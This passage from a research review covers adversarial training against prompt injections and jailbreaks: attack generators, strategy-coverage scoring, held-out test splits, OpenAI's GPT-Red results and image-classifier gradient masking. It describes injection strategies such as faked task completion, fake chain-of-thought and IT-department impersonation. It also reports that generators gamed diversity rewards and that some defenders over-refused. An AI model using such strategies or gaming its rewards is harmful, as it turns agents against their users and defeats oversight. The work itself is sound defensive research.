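To test their explanation, He and colleagues needed to measure how many strategies a collection contains without relying on a fixed list. They adapted a jailbreak research method, which learns a set of strategies from the collection's attacks and then checks how well those strategies account for attacks from other sources.

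First, a language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more strategy records. Each record contains a short name for the strategy, the passage that uses it, and an explanation of how that passage redirects the agent. The explanation leaves out task details. For a malicious email to the office assistant, it might describe how the attacker pretends the user's request is already finished, without mentioning the file the attacker wants.

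An embedding model then turns each explanation into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Thousands of these vectors describe much the same strategies in different words, and some describe mixtures. The researchers compress them by solving an optimisation problem known as sparse dictionary learning:

min over D, Γ of ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Each column of X is the vector for one explanation. D is the dictionary, whose 32 columns represent basic strategies that the researchers call primitives. Γ contains the weights for combining primitives to rebuild each explanation. The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second is the total size of the weights, multiplied by a constant α, and it favours solutions that use only a few primitives for each explanation. (The columns of D can have a length of at most 1. Otherwise the computer could make the weights tiny by making the primitives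 huge.)

The primitives are still only numbers. For each one, the computer finds the original explanations that contribute most to it, and a language model uses them to write a name and description. One primitive in the study covers attacks that pretend the current task is finished and then reset the agent's instructions. Another covers attacks that present the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list.

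To score a new attack, the language model again extracts its strategies, and the computer finds the few primitives that best rebuild each one. A second language model, the grader, receives descriptions of the top five primitives. It breaks the new strategy into components, gives critical components a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1, and calculates the share of the total weight that the known primitives cover. A share of at least 95% earns a rating of 5, 85% a 4, 75% a 3, 30% a 2, and anything lower a 1. The grader subtracts a point if a critical component is missing, but the rating can't go below 1.

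The Explainability Score is the average of this rating over the attack's strategies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the dictionary already contains those strategies.

A new strategy can score 0 even when the dictionary covers more than half of it. Suppose a strategy has two critical components and one minor component, and the dictionary covers one critical component and the minor one. The covered share is 3 out of 5, or 60%, which earns a 2. The missing critical component reduces this to 1, which corresponds to a score of 0. An average score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that a collection covers a fifth of all strategies.

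He et al. divided each collection into periods of 25 training steps. At the end of each period, they built a dictionary from everything found so far and scored ChatInject attacks against it. The score should keep rising if a generator keeps finding strategies relevant to ChatInject. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two periods.

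Adding attacks can't remove a strategy from a collection, so the downward drift reflects how the measure works. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the dictionary. The dictionary has only 32 primitives, and a rare strategy can disappear from it when thousands of explanations describe common ones. The score therefore depends on how balanced a collection is as well as how many strategies it contains.

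Balance may matter for training too, because the model may rarely see a strategy that is rare in the collection. In the later stages of the study, reinforcement learning ran for 200 steps with 12 tasks each, and a quarter of the tasks had no attacks. That left about 1,800 attacked tasks, so the model saw fewer than a quarter of the 8,299 attacks in the largest collection.

### Why varied wording can hide repeated strategies

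Both generators already had features meant to encourage variety. PISmith gets a bonus for unpredictable word choice, but the bonus shrinks once enough attacks succeed, which is when the generator is most likely to settle on one strategy. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that shared few phrases or had distant embeddings. The generator got these rewards by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, while keeping the same strategy.

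Such measures compare whole texts, and much of a text has nothing to do with its strategy. Two emails might both pose as notices from the IT department but share hardly any words, because one asks the office assistant to forward the payroll and the other asks it to cancel a meeting. Data that uses a single strategy across 385 tasks can therefore look very diverse.

Damianakis and Psounis found that embedding measures and technique counts can rank attack collections differently. Across all the tasks they tested, the attacks of a generator called PIMiner were as diverse as AutoPI's by one embedding measure and more diverse by another, but they covered 22 techniques while AutoPI's covered 31. An audit that reports only embedding distances could wrongly rank PIMiner's attacks as more diverse.

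### Rewarding a generator for new strategies

He and colleagues next built a generator of their own, PIPETTE-Red, which earns a reward for new strategies as well as for success:

coverage reward = success × (1 − Explainability Score)

Success is 1 if the agent carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. Without this factor, the generator could get the coverage reward by writing nonsense, which no dictionary would explain. A successful attack that uses a familiar strategy gets almost no coverage reward, but it still gets the ordinary reward for success.

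The researchers rebuilt the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old strategy records and adding records from successful attacks that had scored below 0.5. With a fixed dictionary, the generator could have found one new strategy and repeated it for the rest of the run. It could also have returned to an old strategy and earned the reward again if the dictionary had contained only recent attacks.

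PIPETTE-Red compromised more tasks than either of the other generators. Against Qwen3-4B, it compromised 70.54% of tasks and supplied 8,299 attacks. Against Llama, it compromised 41.07% and supplied 2,112. Its scores on ChatInject reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama.

Training on its attacks also gave the strongest defence in all four settings. For Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate among the three test attacks was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised training. For Llama, the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%. This time the largest collection gave the best defence, so size alone does not make a collection worse.

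The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request, and gives it feedback on individual tokens rather than only on the final result. The Genetic attack succeeded on 5% of tasks against a Qwen3.6-27B model trained this way, compared with 30% for one trained with SecOPD and 70% for the undefended model. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. These large improvements combine the effects of the attacks with those of the new training method. Only the four comparisons that used standard training give much evidence about the effect of the attacks alone.

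### Other differences between the collections

Even in those four comparisons, the number of tasks and the number of attacks per task changed along with strategy coverage. At each step, RL-Hammer wrote 32 attacks for each of four tasks, PISmith wrote 16 for each of four, and PIPETTE-Red wrote six for each of 12. Over 250 steps, RL-Hammer and PISmith therefore each drew about 1,000 tasks, counting repeats, while PIPETTE-Red drew 3,000. The pool held 560 tasks, so RL-Hammer and PISmith drew each task fewer than two times on average, compared with more than five for PIPETTE-Red.

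More visits give a generator more chances to compromise each task at least once, which may explain part of PIPETTE-Red's higher success rate. They also spread the attacks over more situations, which could improve the training data even if the strategies were the same. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling and don't claim that low coverage is the only reason for weak defences.

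The choice of test tasks adds some uncertainty because the researchers selected 40 tasks on which static attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes good use of resource-intensive attacks, but the rates don't estimate performance across AgentDojo, and the tasks may suit Llama less well. Both models in the four comparisons are small, as was the 4-billion-parameter model that wrote the TAP and Genetic attacks.

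The coverage measure has weaknesses. The grader is a 14-billion-parameter language model, and nobody has compared its ratings with human judgements. An even smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, extracts the strategies. PIPETTE-Red was trained on rewards from this scoring system, so it may have learned to write attacks that the system scores as new. ChatInject is only one family of attacks, so a collection with a low score lacks the strategies behind ChatInject but may contain many others.

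Still, PIPETTE-Red's defences did better on the actual attacks as well as on the score, which would be unlikely if PIPETTE-Red had only exploited the grader. The study gives good evidence that a generator's success rate is a poor guide to how useful its attacks are for training, but weaker evidence that coverage explains the difference.

### Diversity in other attack generators

He and colleagues tested a similar diversity reward in their earlier study. They divided each run of a generator into phases of 50 steps and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the fifth. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Both trends were as expected, but the first defender in the run with the reward was much more vulnerable, and the final defenders differed by only five percentage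 points.

Self-play may produce more varied attacks without an explicit reward for variety. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one language model alternates between writing jailbreaks and defending against them. Its attacks were 21.8% more diverse, measured by embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the starting requests had little in common. Wallace, Williams and colleagues suggested that human attacks also become more varied when the model keeps changing, because the attackers have to find new tricks.

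The self-play defenders were also more robust. Adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, succeeded against them 53.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a model trained on a fixed set of attacks. When both models also trained on ordinary conversations, the rates were 24.0% and 43.2%. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 65.5%, but that compares 69.5% with 24.0%, so it includes the effect of the ordinary conversations. Self-play changes the difficulty and timing of the attacks as well as their variety, so we can't tell from these results how much variety contributed.

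Comparing collections of adversarial data by attack success rate alone can favor the least diverse one. In one version of Self-RedTeam, the model could not reason privately before writing. Its attacks were the least diverse, yet attacks on the resulting defender succeeded in only 6.2% of cases. Much of that apparent robustness probably came from over-refusal, because the defender answered 47% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 92% for the version with private reasoning.

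Attackers with higher success rates can also produce more varied attacks. PIPETTE-Red had both the highest success rate and the highest coverage scores. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that, among trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks. But it also found that reinforcement learning did not automatically make attacks more diverse, and that an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers.

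The PIPETTE study does not compare collections of the same size that differ in coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite one such comparison for jailbreaks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Dabas and colleagues, found that robustness to unseen attacks improved with coverage while the size of the training set stayed fixed. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a defender on AutoPI's own attacks. A developer with two collections of prompt injections could compare them at equal size by drawing the same number of attacks per task from each, using only tasks that both cover, and training one copy of the model on each sample.

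## Testing on attacks kept out of training

A model can pass a test on unseen attacks and still fail against other unseen attacks, because attacks can be new in different ways. A malicious email may differ from the training emails only in its wording, or it may use another strategy, target another task or come from another author. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate models, notes that the split between training and test data determines which form of generalisation a test measures, so no single split is right for every purpose.

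### Six ways to split the attacks

Suppose the developer of the office assistant has a large collection of attacks and must decide which to save for testing. The table lists six options, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The last column gives a common cause of leakage, which occurs when something meant to be new in the test also appeared in training.

| Split | Attacks saved for testing | Claim that a good result supports | How leakage arises |
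|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A tenth of the emails, chosen by chance | The assistant resists close relatives of its training attacks | Rewordings of one email end up on both sides |
| By strength | The emails that succeeded most often against an earlier model | It resists the strongest attacks from the same source | Strong and weak emails use the same strategies |
| By task | Emails aimed at a task absent from training, such as booking travel | Its protection isn't tied to particular tasks | One attack text appears with different targets filled in |
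| By strategy | Every email that works in one particular way, such as posing as the IT department | It resists a strategy absent from training | Some emails that use the strategy carry the wrong label |
| By domain | Attacks hidden somewhere other than email, such as in program files | Its protection carries over to other tools and settings | Familiar strategies appear in a new place |
| By author or generator | Attacks from people or programs that supplied no training data | It resists attackers with different habits | Both sources copy the same published attacks |

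The order is approximate. Two generators can use the same strategies, so a test on another generator's attacks may be easier than a test on an unfamiliar strategy. A tester can combine splits, for example by using another author's attacks in a new domain. But testing on a fixed set of attacks can't show that a model resists attackers who adapt to it.

### How much the split changes the score

The clearest comparisons between splits come from detectors, separate classifiers that label incoming text as malicious or harmless. Most detectors are small, so researchers can retrain one many times.

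Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a detector on synthetic prompts. It labelled every prompt correctly in a random tenth of the training pool. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% on a second test that included three types of attack absent from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and instructions in other languages. Labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0% on that test.

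The random split was easy partly because Akhi built the prompts from shared templates, so about 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. In the harder test, every attack the detector missed was of a type it had not trained on. Among those types, it caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the encoded ones, so a good result on one held-out type is weak evidence about another.

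Very little leakage is enough to spoil such a test. When Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split instructions to more than 4,000 training prompts, accuracy on the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The gain persisted on attacks with different opening phrases and encodings. However, the detector had largely learned to treat all encoded text as an attack. In a separate test, it let through 92.0% of harmless encoded prompts before the change and 9.3% afterwards. A held-out attack set should therefore include harmless inputs that look similar to the attacks.

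In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how well detectors identify attacks when a whole dataset is kept out of training. He combined 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary text and trained detectors that read a language model's internal activations. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

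Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A detector can therefore do well by learning that prompts formatted like one jailbreak collection are malicious and that Enron emails are harmless. Fomin showed that such cues were available by training another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was correct 96.6% of the time. These cues can't be the only cause, because a gap remained for datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text.

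Narrow training can also transfer well. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that learns which of a model's attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) to strengthen or weaken. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training on harmful requests with no jailbreak around them, and 96.6% after training on three attack families. This may work because a jailbreak still contains a harmful request that the model can learn to recognise. A prompt injection often asks for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding a file, so there is less reason to expect the same result.

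### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

In its work on GPT-Red, published in July 2026, OpenAI applied several of these splits to a commercial model. GPT-Red is the attacking model that generated prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 on attacks, tasks and domains they had kept out of its training.

Wallace and colleagues first split GPT-Red's attacks by strength. They ran each attack several times against a defending model, trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded least often, and tested it on the other half. This test is harder than one using a random split, but GPT-Red generated both halves. They label the test attacks "IID", meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training data.

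Splitting attacks by strength has the same drawback as choosing questions because they fooled BERT, since some attacks end up in the stronger half by luck. The tester should therefore rerun the chosen attacks on the control model and use the new success rate as the baseline.

To split the data by task, the researchers held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search or function calling (where a model uses outside programs). They also held out the whole domain of agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs tools to complete software projects. But this domain was new only to GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red had trained on attacks in it. Any general strategy that GPT-Red learned there could still have reached GPT-5.6 through attacks in other domains.

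On the held-out attacks, datasets and domain, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every set and 89% in the best one. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%. Still, attacks on the hardest set may have succeeded nearly half the time.

In automated tests, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition held in 2025. It could query the model and refine its attacks. Its success rate fell with each release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6, averaged over attempts. The researchers also replayed attacks that people had written for the competition, and none worked on GPT-5.6, though a grading error initially marked one as a success.

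The largest improvement was on fake chain-of-thought attacks. These imitate the private reasoning a model writes before it acts, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

In the post announcing the work, OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes the user's message. The published failure rates for GPT-5.6 range from zero, on the replayed human attacks, to somewhere below 50%, so readers need to know which attacks a given rate covers.

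### What the GPT-5.6 results support

The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is between two releases that differ in far more than their adversarial data. Guo and colleagues' experiment on GPT-5-Mini shows the effect of training better because it started from a single base model, although it also added some ordinary tasks. Its tests included some that other researchers had built. On TensorTrust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game, resistance rose from 76% to 91% when the instructions under attack came from the developer. On an internal test of conflicts between developers' and users' instructions, it rose from 83% to 95%. On a similar test of conflicts between system and developer instructions, it stayed at 86%.

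These gains are much smaller than GPT-5.6's 90.7 points, partly because GPT-5-Mini was already fairly robust. They are still evidence that adversarial training can help against attacks from other sources, but unevenly.

A second problem with the GPT-5.6 results is that OpenAI's own attacking models supplied most of the test. They produced five of the six sets of direct prompt injections, and only TensorTrust came from outside. The fake chain-of-thought set came from a training run that specialised in that strategy. GPT-Red uses the same strategy, so GPT-5.6 very probably trained on examples of it. The 95.9% result therefore shows that OpenAI largely fixed a serious known weakness, but not how GPT-5.6 would handle a strategy that GPT-Red never found.

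The same problem affects the automated exercise, even though GPT-Red could refine its attacks. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The exercise is still demanding because GPT-Red is a strong attacker. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. But training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would better test whether weaknesses remain.

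The human attacks avoid this problem because people wrote them without GPT-Red, but they wrote each one to beat an older model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competition's organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks across 15 models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. Of all the replayed attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Opus.

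A robust model can therefore score close to 100% on replayed attacks even if the same people would succeed by attacking it directly. Many of the attacks also failed when the organisers replayed them against the same models they had originally worked on, so some had probably succeeded by chance.

The human attacks were not entirely new in strategy either. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attacks into 27 strategies, and GPT-Red also used the one with the highest success rate, fake chain of thought. So the test holds out the people who wrote the attacks, but not every strategy they used.

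### Training on one attack type and testing on another

To measure how far protection transfers, researchers can train a separate model on each type of attack and test every model on all the types. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* presents a matrix of such results for rerankers, which sort search results by how well they match a query, and for two other kinds of model.

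Three of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first or they reach 512 steps. Simple edits change letters or move words. Token swaps use the model's gradients to choose replacements, and word swaps use a second language model to find replacements that fit the context. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if this raises the passage's score, which it should never do. The table gives success rates against rerankers, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

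| Training | Simple edits | Token swaps | Word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| Token swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| Embedding shifts | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
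| All four combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

Training on inserted text almost eliminated successful inserted-sentence attacks, but token swaps succeeded every time against the trained model, and in fewer steps than against the control model. Training on simple edits slowed all three editing attacks but gave no protection against inserted sentences. Their success rate rose from 21.1% to 23.0%, which could be chance on its own. However, when the researchers varied the strength of this training, insertions tended to succeed more often at higher strengths.

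How well protection transfers also depends on the model. For reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, training on inserted text reduced the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, while training on embedding shifts reduced it only to 89.0%.

Combining the four kinds of training gave the broadest protection, and the researchers recommend it. But most of the combined model's good results are on attack types it trained on. None of the models trained on word swaps, and these attacks succeeded only slightly less often against the combined model (92.4%) than against the control (93.8%), though they needed about a third more steps. A developer who trains on every available attack type has no unfamiliar type left for testing, so it's worth reserving at least one from the start.

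### The distribution gap

A model may also fail because its training covered too few ways of asking for the same thing. Hu and colleagues call this the distribution gap and use it to explain the failures on translated and past-tense requests.

Most work on adversarial training has focused on finding the most effective attack on a given request. Hu and colleagues instead used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write prompts that would naturally lead to that answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were about to train.

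They then trained one version of Llama 3 8B on these prompts, one on embedding shifts, and one on both. The table compares attack success rates against these versions on a separate list of 100 harmful requests. The token search attack looks for a string to add to the request, and the random changes attack tries many randomly altered copies of the request.

| Training | Token search | Random changes | Newly generated prompts |
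|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Embedding shifts | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Generated prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% |
| Generated prompts and embedding shifts | 8% | 0% | 32% |

The second model held up very well against token search and random changes but failed against 88% of the generated prompts, which read much more like ordinary requests. Testing it with only the first two attacks would therefore have overstated its robustness. Three other defences for Llama, including *MIXAT*'s, which had trained on several kinds of attack, failed against 77% to 94% of the generated prompts. The model trained only on generated prompts remained vulnerable to random changes.

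The last column is a fair held-out test for the models that never trained on generated prompts. It is a much easier test for the other two, because the same diffusion model wrote both their training prompts and the test prompts. The 32% therefore measures protection against new prompts from a generator already used in training. The main experiments did not include past-tense or translated requests, so we don't know how much this training helps with the failures that motivated it.

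Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap that remains when a diffusion model supplies the prompts:

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

R_pop is the average worst-case loss over everything people might write, and R_diff is the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. M is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones. The bound shows that a more realistic generator brings training closer to the real goal. But nobody can measure ε for all of natural language, so the bound gives no guarantee for any particular model.

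As an easy precaution, testers can rewrite held-out harmful requests in simple ways, such as by changing the tense, language or level of formality. A model that resists an elaborate attack string but answers a translated request has a weakness that almost anyone could exploit.

### How public test sets lose their value

Once the test attacks enter training, even a well-designed split no longer shows whether a model resists attacks it hasn't seen. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers can raise their scores by training on openly published prompts, without making their models more robust. It also cites research that found most public benchmarks stay useful for almost no time.

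Test attacks can influence a model's development without anyone intending to cheat. Public attacks get copied into other collections, and a developer may unknowingly train on those copies. A developer might also keep the test set out of training but use it to choose between 20 versions of a model. Part of the winning version's score will then come from luck on those particular attacks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests how much lower scores might be on attacks kept out of training. The paper tested guardrail models, which screen requests for harmful content, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, handling 91.0% correctly, but it handled only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%.

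The researchers suggest that the models had overfitted to the public prompts or had seen them in training. That is plausible, but the new prompts disguised harmful requests as professional work and may simply have been harder. A tester could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts in the same styles as the public ones. A large drop on those would suggest memorisation.

Public tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reports that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate better models from worse ones.

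The usual remedy is to keep test attacks private and replace them regularly. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of the successful attacks from the 2025 competition, all against an open-weight model, and plan to collect new attacks every quarter. But they gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to help it make its systems more robust. A developer can therefore train on attacks that were never made public. Anyone who uses such a test set needs to know which attacks each company received, and whether it received them before it trained the model being tested.

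## Checking that the attack is strong enough

A model that withstands an attack may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak. Testing with attacks therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness. If an attack makes a classifier mislabel 40 of 100 photographs, the classifier's robust accuracy on them is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that limit to zero. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be wrong, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing.

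Researchers first learned this with image classifiers. Several of the main studies below date from 2017 to 2020 and tested models that are now outdated, but the same mistakes are still easy to make.

### How gradient masking hides errors

The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's loss, and takes a small step in that direction. PGD repeats this process, moving the image back to the limit whenever a step goes beyond the permitted change. The attack works only if the gradient leads toward images the model misclassifies. In gradient masking, the gradient doesn't lead to these images, even though they still exist within the limit.

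Suppose a classifier judges a photograph by a single number x, its change in brightness, and the attacker may choose any x from −0.5 to 0.5. The classifier's score for the correct label is s = 3 − 10x, and it answers correctly when s is positive. It is therefore wrong whenever x is above 0.3. Its confidence in the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the loss is −log p, so:

slope of the loss = 10 × (1 − p)

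At x = 0, p is 0.953 and the slope is 0.47. The attack follows the slope upwards, passes 0.3 and finds an error.

Now suppose training multiplies the score by 100, to s = 300 − 1000x. The classifier still gives the same answer for every x, but p at x = 0 is so close to 1 that the slope is about 5 × 10^−128, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The attack never moves, so the tester records the model as robust, even though random guessing would still find an error one time in five.

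*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 classifier on which PGD was ineffective because almost every entry in the gradient was zero. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the same attack much stronger without changing any of the classifier's answers. The problem also occurs in practical systems. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers for voting data and traced them to rounding in models that were completely confident.

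### Training on single-step attacks

Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. The min-max objective requires training on the worst permitted change to each image. Approximating that change well takes many steps, so some developers take only one to save computing power. The model can then reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by making that single step point in a useless direction.

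*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) tested an Inception v3 classifier that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classifier mislabelled 26.6% of images when single-step attacks were calculated on the classifier itself, and 36.3% when they were calculated on a different, undefended model and transferred. The attacker did better without access to the classifier, which should not happen if the classifier's gradients are useful to the attacker.

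The average gradient in this case was larger than in an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 compared with 0.10), but the loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient was a poor guide to the loss further away. Checking for zero gradients would therefore have missed the problem.

This failure, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) named catastrophic overfitting, can appear suddenly during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a run in which robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data. The single-step attack used in training still failed to fool the model, so the drop was not visible in the training log.

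Pan then repeated the training and saved the model every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% while robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. Under a three-step attack, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, even as ten-step PGD broke the model. A developer who tested the model with an attack only slightly stronger than the one used in training would have thought it was becoming more robust when it had lost most of its robustness.

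The damage had almost no effect on the training loss, so training did not undo it. A running average of the model's weights stayed robust throughout. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed model, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. To fix this, Pan runs ten-step PGD on separate images after every pass and returns to the averaged weights if robust accuracy drops. This worked in every run of a training method designed for it, but failed with plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifted too.

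### Re-testing published defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking caused by the defence's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's paper had set on the attacker.

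Some of these defences processed the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation normally but substituted a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, a technique they called BPDA. Other defences changed the image randomly, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random changes. One of these defences, which randomly resized and padded each image, had kept 32.8% accuracy against its developers' strongest attack. Averaging the gradient reduced that to zero.

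The result for thermometer encoding, which converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, matters most for adversarial training. Its developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% they measured for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack that generated the training examples, so the model had never learned to resist strong attacks. The original tests had included a warning sign, because adversarial images made using another model lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack with full access to the model did.

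The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% robust accuracy. The other kept only 15%, even though the attack was limited to smaller changes, but its developers had never claimed much more.

Athalye and colleagues designed their attacks by hand for each defence. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test designed to need no adjustment. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients can't affect it.

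One of the PGD versions uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss designed to avoid the scaling problem:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models that had no random components, and 48 of them had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The table gives the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models.

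| Defence | Original paper | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The first model gives similar results under all three gradient attacks, and Square Attack is weaker, as expected. The second model looked more robust than the first in its original paper but is much less robust. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the strongest attack on k-Winners-Take-All, which suggests gradient masking, and FAB did not fool the model on any additional images. The most extreme case was another CIFAR-10 model that labelled 89.5% of images correctly under PGD with the ordinary loss and none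 under PGD with the DLR loss.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every model. Its best-known ranking covers CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value. In April 2026, it listed 98 defended models, the newest from 2024. The top model labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, while an undefended model scored 94.78% on unaltered images and zero under attack. The model by Mądry and colleagues was in 79th place with 44.04% under attack, so the record has risen by about 30 points since 2018. On the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best result under attack was 42.66%.

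AutoAttack can also be too weak, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated. MeanSparse, which adds a component to an adversarially trained model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place. PGD with BPDA reduced that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls it the most robust model, based on the higher figure. A defence based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers transferred attacks from the model it was built on. k-Winners-Take-All fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack 30 times. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, the organisers invite attacks designed for particular entries, partly so that developers don't tune their defences to AutoAttack.

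### Diagnostic checks

Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack behaves as a working attack should. The table lists the main checks.

| What should happen | What it suggests if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| More steps never make the attack weaker, and doubling them eventually makes no difference | The search is getting stuck, or the tester stopped it too early |
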